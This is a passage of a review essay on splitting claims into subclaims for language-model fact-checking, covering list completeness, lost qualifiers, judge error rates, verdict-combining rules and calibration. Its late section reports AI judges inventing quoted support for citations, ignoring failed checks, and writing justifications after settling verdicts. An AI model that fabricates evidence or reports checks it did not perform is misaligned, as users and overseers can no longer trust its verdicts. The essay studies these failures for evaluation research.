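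Asking a model to look for these errors and revise its list can help. On a set of ChatGPT answers to general-knowledge questions, revision raised balanced accuracy with FActScore's lists from 57.9% to 67.0%. The same checker scored 65.3% without any splitting, so most of the gain came from recovering accuracy that splitting had lost. With VeriScore's lists, accuracy rose only from 67.3% to 68.3%.

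### Measuring what is missing

Metropolitansky and Larson judge a list by whether its items follow from the text, cover the text's verifiable content, and include enough context. To measure coverage, they break each sentence into separate pieces of information. In "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", the verifiable pieces are the number of stars and the number of stripes. A list with only "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" is accurate but leaves out both numbers.

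One test for missing context is to have a model rewrite each item with as much context as possible, then have a fact-checking system judge both versions. Missing context is a problem if the verdicts differ, or if the evidence found for the original item doesn't support the fuller one.

"Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims" uses GPT-4o to compare four methods on answers from Microsoft Copilot. They include Claimify, which the paper introduces, and DnD, the joint method behind DNDSCORE.

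| Method | Items that follow from the text | Verifiable details covered |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |

VeriScore's items were almost always faithful to the text, but they missed 44% of its verifiable details. Checking that each item is accurate therefore shows little about what the list leaves out.

Claimify is designed to remove content it classifies as unverifiable and to skip sentences whose ambiguity it cannot resolve. This may be sensible when checking a long answer, but not when deciding whether to accept a claim under the closed-world rule, because deleting a part that no evidence could support could turn a rejection into an acceptance.

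Some manual reviews have found better lists. *VetScore* (2026), a study of fact-checking for veterinary answers, reports problems in 11 of 120 passages, but most were minor and none was an omission. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), reviewers found that only 1 of 410 items misstated its source, while 13 needed more context. But nobody wrote these texts to hide a false detail. An adversarial negative, which is written to hide one, may be harder to list completely.

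Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, turned claims from Wikipedia into questions and compared the questions with reference lists of subclaims. The questions covered 89% of the subclaims with o4-mini and 87% with an open model, QwQ-32B. If a claim had four subclaims and a model had an independent 89% chance of covering each one, its list would be complete about 63% of the time. Omissions may well cluster in difficult claims, in which case more lists would be complete.

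### Presuppositions and qualifiers

A *presupposition* is something a statement takes for granted. Roy Dipta and Ferraro give the example of a claim that a Bollywood film won an Oscar in 1928. The claim presupposes that there were Oscars that year, but the first ceremony was in 1929. A model might generate a question about which Bollywood film won without first generating one about whether there were any Oscars in 1928.

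In this method, a model turns the claim into questions, then rewrites them to remove presuppositions. The example becomes a series of three questions: Was there an Oscar in 1928? Did a Bollywood film win it? Which film was it? A reasoning model then uses these questions to judge the claim.

Most of the benefit came from asking questions rather than from removing their presuppositions. Ordinary questions raised balanced accuracy by 0.5 to 4.8 points across three prompts on biomedical and Wikipedia claims. Removing presuppositions then changed it by −1.8 to +1.0 points, and lowered it in two of the three results on Wikipedia claims. Roy Dipta and Ferraro describe the benefit as consistent, but these figures show only a small and uneven gain, possibly because false presuppositions are rare in these datasets.

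Models can also lose qualifiers, the words that limit or extend what a claim asserts. Each shortened item below leaves out something that could make the original false:

| Qualifier | Original | Shortened item |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Women of any background may enrol | Women may enrol |
| Time | Unemployment in California fell in March | Unemployment in California fell |
| Quantity | Most patients improved | Some patients improved |
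| Comparison | Drug A relieved pain better than drug B | Drug A relieved pain |
| Exclusivity | Only Japanese women may enrol | Japanese women may enrol |

A list item that leaves out details of the original claim is easy to miss because it still sounds like a fair summary. The shortened item is also easier to support, so a false claim is more likely to be accepted. Several of the false claims about trials in Liu and colleagues' paper depend on such details, including missing qualifiers and changes to the population.

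A prompt can name the words to preserve. *CLAIMGATE* (2026), a system for checking spoken legal and clinical claims, prompts its model to restate the claim "keeping every not, only and number". This instruction is more specific than asking for minimal subclaims, although it doesn't mention phrases such as "regardless of" or "most". Time needs special care because the original claim may not specify it. Metropolitansky and Larson note that "The unemployment rate decreased in California" contains no ambiguous phrase, but nobody can check it properly without knowing the period.

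### Training a model to write the list

Magomere and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to list subclaims. The model first checks whether a sentence contains anything verifiable and adds the context the sentence needs. It next identifies the relationships that the list must preserve, such as cause, time, comparison and negation, and then writes the subclaims.

Magomere and colleagues first trained the model on about 13,700 examples written by a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for correct formatting, for lists that led a separate checker to the right verdict, and for meeting a quality checklist. One checklist item was whether each subclaim kept all the necessary qualifiers.

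They measured the final verdicts with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to supported and unsupported texts.

| Model writing the list | Macro-F1 | Average number of subclaims |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, FActScore prompt | 65.51% | 22.9 |
| 8B, new prompt without training | 69.17% | 7.8 |
| 70B, new prompt without training | 71.30% | 8.2 |
| 405B, new prompt without training | 71.07% | 8.7 |
| 8B, new prompt with training | 71.75% | 8.1 |

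After training, the small model performed about as well as much larger ones. It scored slightly higher than the 70B model, but the difference is too small to show that it writes better lists. The 405B model did no better than the 70B model. Magomere and colleagues suggest that a larger model may add little to the list, or that the checker may not benefit from finer subclaims.

Without the initial examples or the checklist, rewarding the model for formatting and correct verdicts led it to write fewer subclaims. On general-knowledge answers from outside its training data, the average fell from 5.1 to 3.4 subclaims, and macro-F1 fell from 68.6% to 64.9%. Magomere and colleagues did not test the method on benchmarks where a claim depends on several connected facts, so it is unclear how much naming relationships helps with relational constraints.

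### When the difficult constraint is on the list

A complete list can still leave the hardest part of judging a claim undone. In the chart example, the list can include the false subclaim that the advantage at noise level 3 holds across most levels, but that subclaim nearly repeats the original claim, so it is little easier to judge.

To check this constraint, the model has to read both lines at nine noise levels, compare the gaps, and count how many are similar to the gap at level 3, where the scores are about 0.37 and 0.22. If it judges the whole chart by level 3, it will make the same mistake it would have made without the list. A model can wrongly accept a claim because the list omits a constraint or because a listed constraint is hard to check, and a more complete list fixes only the omission.

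The model could write a separate item for each noise level, which would make each check a simple reading of the chart. But the claim is about most levels, so it could be true even if some items failed. The model would have to count how many items pass instead of requiring all of them to pass.

Separate items work better when a claim covers every case. Another of Liu and colleagues' examples uses a table of models that answer questions about images. One false statement about it is that models using a component called TVmax are the most accurate in all attention settings. The table covers three settings: attention to the image, to boxes drawn around objects, or to both. A TVmax model has the highest overall score for images alone and for both, but the table has no TVmax model for boxes alone. Listing one item per setting makes the missing evidence obvious, and the statement fails under the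 closed-world rule.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether models fail because they cannot find the relevant facts. They gave eight models the claim, the source, and a set of separate facts from the evidence. The added facts did not consistently improve accuracy on adversarial negatives, so the main difficulty seems to be combining facts. These facts were not subclaims, but the result suggests that breaking information into simple statements is not enough.

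### Testing a list

Before looking at the evidence, anyone can test whether the items on a list together imply the claim. One way is to try to imagine a case where every item is true but the claim is false. The short list about the trial is incomplete, because the trial could have all three medical requirements but admit only Japanese women.

This test also catches lists whose items aren't connected to each other. "A Bollywood film has won an Oscar" and "There was an Oscar ceremony that year" could both be true even if the film won in a different year, so the list needs an item that connects the film, the award and the year.

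It also helps to check whether each item follows from the claim, which catches invented details and changes such as turning a requirement into a guarantee. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding subclaims that the original text doesn't support. With their own method, this removed an average of only 1.2 out of 43.5 subclaims per biography.

A list that passes both tests is logically equivalent to the claim, so evidence supports the claim exactly when it supports every item. If the verdict is still wrong, the mistake must be in checking the items or combining the results.

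A model can run these tests, but it may again overlook a phrase that it missed when writing the list. A simpler safeguard is to go through the claim phrase by phrase and note which item covers each phrase. In the trial example, no item would match "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background". The chart example would pass, because one of its items nearly repeats the claim. Such an item needs to be split further, if possible, or checked more closely.

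## Checking each subclaim and combining the verdicts

Once the list is complete, the verdict depends on how well the model checks each subclaim and how it, or a separate program, combines the results. If every subclaim must pass, a true claim will be rejected whenever the model wrongly fails even one of them. Wrongly passing a single subclaim can also be enough for a false claim to be accepted.

### How reliable one check is

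Two recent benchmarks measure single checks on the related task of deciding whether a reply meets each constraint in a user's instruction. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) has 141 instructions with 653 constraints. One instruction asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". The reply has two grammatical sentences, but one of them, "A fox hops near a lone tree", contains "e", so the reply meets two constraints and violates the third.

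A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote the replies, because stronger models make too few mistakes for a judge to find. Human annotators marked 555 constraints as met, 33 as partly met and 65 as violated. Seven models then judged the replies. Each received the instruction, the reply and the whole list of constraints, and labelled every constraint in one call. Macro-F1 weights the three labels equally. The last column gives the share of labels that changed at least once when the judge repeated the task five times. Arrows go from the result without reasoning to the result with reasoning.

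| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Labels that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77.5% → 80.9% | 0.592 → 0.616 | 9.5% → 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.1% → 82.8% | 0.607 → 0.637 | 5.7% → 5.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.2% → 84.8% | 0.585 → 0.603 | 2.9% → 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85.5% → 83.6% | 0.518 → 0.569 | 7.4% → 14.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (with reasoning) | 85.8% | 0.598 | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (without reasoning) | 85.3% | 0.529 | 24.2% |
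| Llama 3.2 3B (without reasoning) | 77.0% | 0.441 | 35.4% |

These accuracies are less impressive than they look, because a judge that marked every constraint as met would score 85.0%, which is higher than the models scored in 8 of the 11 settings. That judge would catch no failures, and its macro-F1 would be only about 0.31. The models caught some failures, but they also marked constraints as unmet when the reply had met them.

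The judges were best at recognising constraints that a reply met, worse at recognising violations, and worst by far at recognising partly met constraints. Most judges labelled a partly met constraint "met" more often than "partly met", which is a false acceptance when every part must pass.

Lee and colleagues tested four models with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four but made three of them less consistent. Superficial changes to the prompt, such as reordering the constraints, changed between 3% and 11% of the labels. Many of the new labels corrected mistakes, so a less consistent judge isn't necessarily less accurate. But you can't tell much from a single run about how close a decision was.

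Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) found in *SEQUOR* that judges erred in the other direction. To choose a model to grade replies in their benchmark of long conversations, they paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks. For each pair, they had Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 each write one answer that met the constraint and one that deliberately broke it. The four candidate judges caught 98.1–98.8% of the violations but recognised only 84.9–91.1% of the answers that were meant to comply.

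Much of the difference probably comes from how the violations were produced. An answer written to break a constraint tends to break it plainly, much like a standard negative. The violations in MCJudgeBench are subtler because they come from a small model's failed attempts to comply. The low recognition of compliant answers may also be partly an artefact, since Canaverde and colleagues inspected only some of the answers by hand, and a few may not have complied.

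Neither benchmark tests claims against evidence, so their error rates don't apply directly to checking subclaims. Their results suggest that a judge's chance of missing a false subclaim depends heavily on how obviously false it is, and that judges reject true subclaims often enough to matter.

### What evidence each check sees

The verdict on a subclaim also depends on what the model reads alongside it. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, using rumours that spread on Twitter during five breaking news events. GPT-3.5 split 399 complex claims into 1,169 subclaims, which the researchers then reviewed. Annotators labelled each subclaim true, false or unverified, and highlighted the sentences in news articles that justified the label.

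Qwen3-14B then classified whole claims as true or false. Some versions of the prompt repeated all of a claim's evidence after every subclaim, while others included only the sentences that the annotators had highlighted for each subclaim.

| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The claim and all its evidence, with no subclaims | 0.564 |
| Subclaims with correct labels, all evidence repeated | 0.587 |
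| Subclaims with correct labels, matched evidence | 0.627 |
| Subclaims without labels, all evidence repeated | 0.581 |
| Subclaims without labels, matched evidence | 0.549 |

With correct labels, the score rose by 0.06 when the evidence was matched and by 0.02 when it was repeated, though the smaller rise could be chance. Akhter and colleagues also tried subclaims without labels on two other datasets, repeating all the evidence each time. On COVID-Fact, a set of health claims, the score hardly changed, from 0.737 to 0.725. On MMM-Fact, where each claim has six to ten sources, it fell from 0.755 to 0.688.

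They conclude that splitting a claim helps only when each part has its own evidence and a reliable label. With matched evidence but no labels (the last row of the table), the model scored lower than with no subclaims, although its balanced accuracy was slightly higher (62.2% compared with 60.7%). The model seems to have benefited mainly from being told the right answer about each part, which no working system can count on.

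Length may account for some of the harm from repeated evidence. The researchers cut off anything beyond 40,960 tokens in those prompts. Liu and colleagues' decomposition prompt gives the evidence only once, so it avoids this problem.

Akhter and colleagues then replaced the correct labels with predicted ones. With Qwen3-14B's own labels, the score was 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. Labels from a smaller trained model gave similar scores, 0.584 and 0.442. Annotators had still selected the matched evidence, so the higher figures are optimistic for a system that has to find its own passages.

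The study also doesn't test the rule that every subclaim must pass. One claim was that a Germanwings jet carrying 148 people had crashed in southern France. There were 150 people on board, so the annotators marked that subclaim false, but the whole claim still counts as true in the dataset. The prompt likewise has the model weigh subclaims by importance. Under the closed-world rule, the wrong number would be enough to reject the claim.

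Even so, the results help explain why earlier studies disagreed about splitting claims. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) split each claim into facts, usually two to four, had a model check each fact against the entire document, and accepted the claim only if every fact passed. Splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6% and changed that of seven smaller checkers by between −3.3 and +1.2 points. The cost of checking about 13,000 claims with GPT-4 roughly doubled, from $107 to $212. Tang and colleagues advise against splitting until it brings a clear benefit.

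Their checks had no matched evidence, so a large gain was unlikely according to Akhter and colleagues' account. GPT-4 may also have handled claims with so few parts well without splitting them, which would fit Hu and colleagues' finding that strong checkers gain less from splitting. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that some checkers do not perform best on the smallest possible subclaims, so a list that suits one checker can hinder another. If splitting made GPT-4 reject more of both the supported and the unsupported claims, its balanced accuracy could stay the same.

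Tang and colleagues add that splitting a claim may still help find evidence, even where it doesn't help judge that evidence. Studies that include a search can therefore get different results from those that supply the document.

Broader evidence sometimes works better, though. In *FactReasoner*, Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) tested a system on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, averaging 31 facts each. One version compared each fact with up to three Wikipedia passages retrieved for it. Another compared each fact with the passages retrieved for all the facts in the biography. With Llama 3.1 70B, the second version raised F1 from 0.71 to 0.83, because a passage retrieved for one fact often settled another.

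The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Akhter and colleagues' annotators could read the articles as they chose sentences, whereas a search can miss passages that matter. In the breast cancer example, a search for "geographic or ethnic background" could easily miss a line that mentions only Japanese women. The studies also differ because FactReasoner compares one fact with one passage at a time, so adding passages doesn't lengthen any prompt. If the whole record fits in the prompt, including it in every separate check is probably safer than selecting passages for each subclaim.

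### What follows when every subclaim must pass

Even with the right evidence, each check has some chance of error. Suppose a claim has *n* subclaims and the judge fails a true one with probability *e*. Suppose also that an unsupported claim has exactly one false subclaim, which the judge passes with probability *m*. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one subclaim makes a mistake on another no more or less likely, then:

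- the judge accepts a supported claim with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ;
- the judge accepts an unsupported claim with probability *m*(1 − *e*)ⁿ⁻¹.

The table uses *e* = 0.05 and *m* = 0.3. Its last column assumes that half of all claims are supported.

| Subclaims | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 93% |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 84% |
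| 6 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 74% |
| 12 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 64% |

Both acceptance rates fall as the list grows, but the ratio of the first to the second stays at (1 − *e*)/*m*, which is about 3.2 here. An accepted claim is therefore supported 76% of the time, however long the list is. Going from one subclaim to six lowers the false acceptance rate from 0.30 to 0.23, but this isn't an improvement, because throwing out 23% of the accepted claims at random would have the same effect on both rates.

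Some of the extra rejections are also correct, but for the wrong reason. With 12 subclaims, the judge misses the false one 30% of the time, but in 43% of those cases it mistakenly fails a true subclaim and rejects the claim anyway. This happens with about 13% of unsupported claims, and a benchmark that records only the final verdict would count them as successes.

The same formulas show when listing subclaims helps. A judge that checks only the conspicuous part of a claim accepts adversarial negatives and supported claims equally often, 95% of the time if *e* is 0.05. With six listed subclaims and *m* = 0.3, the judge accepts 74% of supported claims and 23% of adversarial negatives, so it is much better at telling them apart. But relational subclaims are harder to judge. If *m* is 0.8, the judge accepts 74% of supported claims and 62% of adversarial negatives, so the list makes it much stricter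 but only slightly better at distinguishing the two. Liu and colleagues found that stricter prompts similarly reduced acceptances of both kinds of claim, and plotted the results as an ROC curve.

With 12 subclaims, lowering *e* from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the acceptance rate of supported claims from 54% to 89%, but raises the ratio only from 3.2 to 3.3. Lowering *m* from 0.3 to 0.1 triples the ratio to 9.5 without changing the acceptance rate of supported claims. So if the judge can tell which subclaim is doubtful, checking it more carefully is worth more than rechecking the easy ones.

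To include omissions in the same calculation, let *o* be the chance that the false subclaim is missing from the list. The judge can't reject a subclaim that isn't listed, so *m* becomes *o* + (1 − *o*)*m*. If *o* is 0.2 and *m* is 0.3, the new value is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. With six subclaims in the full list, the share of unsupported claims accepted rises from 23% to 34%, and the ratio falls from 3.2 to 2.2. A judge that rejected every false subclaim on the list would still accept about 15% of unsupported claims.

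The value of 0.05 for *e* may be too low. GPT-oss-120B, the judge that Canaverde and colleagues chose for SEQUOR, correctly passed 88.3% of compliant answers. At that rate, a reply that met six constraints would pass all six checks 47% of the time. SEQUOR counts a reply as successful only if it meets every constraint in force. With three constraints, the judge would fail about 31% of fully compliant replies, so grading errors could explain part of the difficulty that models seem to have with several constraints.

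All these figures assume that errors are independent, which is unlikely to hold exactly. The same model makes every check, often in one call, and a confusing document can cause several mistakes at once. If errors on true subclaims cluster in a few difficult claims, more of the other supported claims are accepted. With 12 subclaims and *e* = 0.05, the share of supported claims accepted can range from 40%, if no two errors fall on the same claim, to 95%, if errors always affect all 12 subclaims at once. If errors are independent, the share is 54%.

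However, clustering cannot make the list better than its check of the false subclaim. An unsupported claim is accepted only if the false subclaim passes or is missing, and a judge that is lenient about everything in a difficult document may pass the false subclaim along with the true ones. In the extreme case, the acceptance rates return to those for a single subclaim, 95% and 30%. Checking subclaims separately might reduce this dependence, as hiding the draft did in chain-of-verification, but separate calls to one model can still make the same mistakes.

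### Turning the results into a verdict

The simplest way to apply the rule is to have a program read each subclaim's label and accept the claim if none has failed. The outcome is predictable, and anyone can trace a rejection to a particular subclaim. With Liu and colleagues' decomposition prompt, the model writes the verdict itself, so it could judge one subclaim unsupported and still accept the claim.

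A program can also handle claims for which "all must pass" is the wrong rule. In *TRUST Agents* (2026), a system for detecting fake news, a model returns a logical formula along with the subclaims, and a program evaluates the formula. For the claim that a drug reduces pain or swelling, one true subclaim is enough. The program turns "if A, then B" into "not A, or B". This works only if the formula is right, so some of the difficulty moves back to the step where the model lists the subclaims.

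When the program can't read the formula, it takes a majority vote among the subclaims. This fallback would wrongly accept the breast cancer claim, because three of its four subclaims are true.

Letting a model weigh the results has the opposite strengths. A model that rereads the evidence can correct a mistaken check and avoid rejecting a true claim. Akhter and colleagues encourage this by prompting the model to treat the subclaims as hypotheses. But the model can also dismiss a false detail as unimportant, which may be reasonable for the number of people on the Germanwings jet but not for the rules on who may enrol in a trial.

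A compromise is to let the model write the verdict and have a program check it. The program in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) keeps a verdict of "supported" only if the model has rated at least one passage as supporting the claim, with a confidence of 0.6 or more, and has reported that the evidence covers what the claim asserts. Otherwise it changes the verdict to "not enough information". These rules catch verdicts that contradict the model's own assessment, but they can't catch a phrase that the model overlooked, because the model would report that the evidence covered everything.

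### Probabilities instead of labels

FactReasoner gives each fact a probability, which preserves information about how close the decision was that a "pass" or "fail" label would discard. Every fact starts at 0.5, and every retrieved passage starts with a high probability of being reliable, such as 0.99. A language model estimates how strongly each passage entails or contradicts the fact, and an algorithm combines the estimates.

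In an example from Marinescu and colleagues, one passage entails a fact with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. If both passages are reliable, the weight for the fact is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the weight against it is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The fact's probability is therefore 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. Allowing for the small chance that a passage is unreliable raises this to 0.32. When a third passage contradicts the second, the probability rises to 0.59.

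With Llama 3.1 70B, the best version of the system reached an F1 of 0.83 on the biographies, while three methods that ask a model about each fact scored between 0.64 and 0.73. The probability calculation may contribute little to this gain, since a version that used the same calculation but compared each fact only with its own passages scored 0.71. Adding relations between passages, which resolves the conflict in the example, left the score at 0.83. Most of the gain seems to come from the larger pool of evidence, which requires many more comparisons. A biography with 31 facts and three passages for each could need almost 2,900, while the simpler methods would need 31.

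FactReasoner also doesn't combine its verdicts on individual facts into an overall verdict. It counts how many facts have a probability above 0.5, which is useful for grading a biography but doesn't settle whether to accept a claim whose parts must all be true. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the probabilities to estimate whether an AI agent has completed a task. For a programming task, the subclaims might be that the agent fixed the reported bug and that it introduced no new ones.

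Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the subclaims are independent once the record of the agent's work is known, which King and colleagues present as an approximation. One low probability lowers a product much more than an average. If five subclaims have a probability of 0.95 and the sixth has 0.1, the average is 0.81 and the product is 0.08. Multiplication also has the same bias against long lists as the pass-or-fail rule, since six subclaims at 0.95 each give a product of 0.74.

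King and colleagues compared three methods on 495 records of agents' work. *Calibration error* is the average gap between a method's confidence and how often the agents succeeded. *AUROC* is the chance that a successful attempt receives a higher confidence than a failed one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt describes how to split the task, and the model gives one probability | 0.38 | 0.73 |
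| The model writes out subclaims and evidence, then gives one probability | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| A separate call scores each subclaim, and a program multiplies the scores | 0.10 | 0.68 |

Asking for subclaims did little to improve calibration until the system scored each subclaim separately and multiplied the scores. Models asked for a single probability were badly overconfident, often giving more than 90% on tasks that agents completed less than half the time, and multiplying several numbers below 1 lowers these estimates. However, the method was worse than the simplest prompt at ranking successes above failures. On attempts by Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, it cut calibration error from 0.19 to 0.11, but AUROC, which measures this ranking, fell from at least 0.64 to 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

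Better calibration still helps people decide whether to rely on an answer, because it shows how much risk they are taking. But a better-calibrated system isn't necessarily better at identifying which answers are wrong.

### When the evidence leaves a subclaim open

When the evidence neither supports nor contradicts a subclaim, a judge can abstain instead of applying the closed-world or open-world rule. It then rejects the claim if the evidence contradicts any subclaim, accepts it if the evidence supports them all, and otherwise leaves it undecided. TRUST Agents does something similar by carrying an "uncertain" label through its formula when the rest of the formula doesn't determine the result.

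In the rumours that Akhter and colleagues studied, annotators marked 34% of the subclaims as unverified. A strict closed-world judge would reject many of those rumours just because reporters had not yet established some detail. Leaving them undecided shows the reader that more evidence could change the answer, but someone then has to deal with them.

Akhter and colleagues argue that abstaining also limits the damage from unreliable checks. Their small trained model labelled 35% of subclaims unverified, while Qwen3-14B labelled 16%. The small model caught only 4% of the false subclaims, compared with Qwen's 31%, and was clearly worse on macro-F1, the usual measure (46% against 57%). But when each subclaim came with matched evidence, the final verdicts were almost as good with the small model's labels as with Qwen's.

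The evidence for this is thin because the small model's results varied widely between runs. The result also depends on what combines the labels. In this study, a language model could reread the evidence and decide the subclaims that the first model had left unverified. Given the same cautious labels, a program that counted every unverified subclaim as a failure would have rejected many claims.

*Missing evidence* also needs a careful definition. *HALLMARK* (2026) examines systems that use language models to check citations against several databases. The models tended to flag a citation if even one database returned no match. They caught 97–99% of the bad citations, compared with 82% for a conservative program, but they also flagged 43–48% of the good ones, compared with 5%. With the same databases and matching method, using a different rule to combine the results changed the false alarm rate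 by a factor of about 15.

The closed-world rule doesn't require such strictness, because each constraint needs only one adequate source, and a real article may be missing from a particular database. Some lookups had also failed for technical reasons, and the models treated these failures as if the database held no record. The system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* records a failed search as a separate outcome, so the failure never counts as a judgment about the evidence.

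## Finding out whether the checks were carried out

A model's response to a decomposition prompt can look like a thorough check without being one. Suppose its list for the breast cancer trial includes the false subclaim that women of any background may enrol. The model might write "supported" beside that item without comparing it with the line about Japanese women. It might mark the item as unsupported but accept the claim anyway because the other three were supported. Or it might decide to accept the claim first and then write a list that justifies the decision.

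### Unchecked items, ignored failures and lists written to fit

Models sometimes pass legal citations without really comparing them with the source. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, asked models whether a cited page of a court ruling supports the statement that cites it. In the hardest cases, Verma changed only the page number, so the page came from the right ruling but usually didn't support the statement. GPT-5 accepted 44.5% of these citations in a set of court opinions.

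In about two-thirds of the cases where GPT-5 wrongly accepted a citation, it claimed that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that wasn't there. In one case, the legal text cited a page for a quotation about judging statements in context, but the page discussed competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 invented a supporting sentence and approved the citation. In 92% of the wrong acceptances where the legal text quoted the ruling directly, the quoted words weren't on the page.

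Partial checks are harder to spot. In one case from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, GPT-5.4 had to decide whether a programmer had merged similar software tests. It found some merged tests and passed the item, but overlooked repetitive tests elsewhere.

In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether models ignore failed checks by giving them the result of every check. Each model saw how two answers compared on five criteria. It could name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on something, the model had to leave the comparison undecided. The prompt banned deciding by majority vote.

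Six open-weight models without reasoning got every clear case right, but they named a winner in 9–81% of the 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the answers. In 577 cases, a model chose the same answer both times, and that answer had always won more criteria. A model that treated the trial claim this way would accept it.

With reasoning switched on, three models broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments, so reasoning models may rarely ignore a failure when they are given the results. They do less well when they have to judge the criteria themselves. GPT-6.1-sol, a recent reasoning model, named a winner in 16 of 45 conflicts between real answers, but it may have scored the criteria differently from the human raters rather than broken the rule.

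Agreement between a list and a verdict doesn't show which came first. Zhang, Li and colleagues (*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, 2026) had models write an explanation either before or after their verdict, and another model assessed whether the explanation supported the verdict. Explanations written afterwards supported the verdict more often in seven of eight settings, probably because a model that has already given a verdict can write to justify it. Liu and colleagues' prompt asks for the subclaims first, but a reasoning model may settle on a verdict in its chain of thought before it writes the list.

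### Scoring the written reasoning

Liu and colleagues had a language model score the reasoning behind verdicts on clinical trial claims. The model scored each reasoning trace from −2 to +2 on each of four dimensions, and the researchers converted the total to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Dimension | −2 | +2 |
|---|---|---|
| Listing constraints | Checks one prominent constraint | Lists every constraint before checking any |
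| Less salient constraints | Stops at the salient constraint | Also checks less salient and relational constraints |
| Limits of the evidence | Accepts because part of the claim fits | Rejects if the claim goes further than the evidence |
| Basis for the verdict | Notes gaps but accepts | Reaches a verdict that follows from all the gaps |

These are the average scores on adversarial negatives:

| Model and prompt | Correct rejections | Wrong acceptances | All traces |
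|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, baseline | 92.3 | 64.3 | 88.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, baseline | 92.1 | 70.9 | 89.2 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, baseline | 91.4 | 65.1 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, open-world | 92.0 | 63.6 | 84.5 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, closed-world | 93.9 | 63.4 | 87.1 |

Liu and colleagues point out that the overall scores rank the three models in the same order as accuracy does. But the overall score mixes correct and wrong traces, so a model that makes fewer mistakes scores higher even if its reasoning is otherwise no better. Among correct rejections, the three models score within a point of each other.

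The rubric also creates part of the gap in scores between correct and wrong traces. Two of its dimensions describe the lowest score as a way of accepting the claim, so a model that checked every constraint but misjudged one would probably lose points for its verdict.

The closed-world prompt raised the score for correct rejections from 91.4 to 93.9, while the score for wrong acceptances fell slightly, from 65.1 to 63.4. Liu and colleagues conclude that the prompt makes reasoning more thorough, but that wrong verdicts still occur when thoroughness falls below a certain level. The increase for correct rejections is small, less than half a point on one dimension if the conversion to the 100-point scale is linear. The prompt also changes which claims the model accepts, so the two averages for wrong acceptances cover different sets of claims.

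The open-world prompt raised the score for correct rejections of standard negatives from 83.0 to 87.7, nearly as much as the closed-world prompt, which raised it to 88.0. Since the open-world prompt doesn't require support for every part of a claim, some of the improvement may come from having any extra instruction.

The analysis covers only one dataset, and a single person checked the automated scores by rating 50 traces. That person's ratings correlated moderately with the automated scores, with an average rank correlation of about 0.47. The results table also has labelling errors. Two rows are labelled as the open-world prompt, but one must be the closed-world prompt because its figures match those in the text. Wrong acceptances are labelled "false negatives", but they should be false positives because correct rejections are labelled "true negatives". Most importantly, Liu and colleagues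 report no scores for the decomposition prompts, so the analysis can't show whether asking for a list made the model check more.

A separate experiment tested whether a model that rejects a wrong answer can identify the mistake. GPT-4o-mini reviewed its own solutions to difficult science questions. When it rejected a wrong solution, it identified the actual error in only 19 of 75 cases, or 24 of 88 with closed-world instructions. A correct rejection is therefore weak evidence that the model found the false constraint.

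Reading a trace also reveals little about which steps affected the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted a model's mathematical reasoning 50 times from each step to see how often it reached the same final answer. In one solution, two steps looked like similar attempts to find a mistake, but one left the probability of reaching that answer unchanged while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the traces identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell far short of the best performance the measurements allowed. Training a model for this task helped considerably with wrong answers but much less with correct ones.

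### Whether the answer depends on the list

Another approach is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, using a model related to Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and 1,200 multiple-choice questions. They compared chain-of-thought prompting, decomposition in one pass, and separate checking, in which a final call to the model used the subanswers to choose an option.

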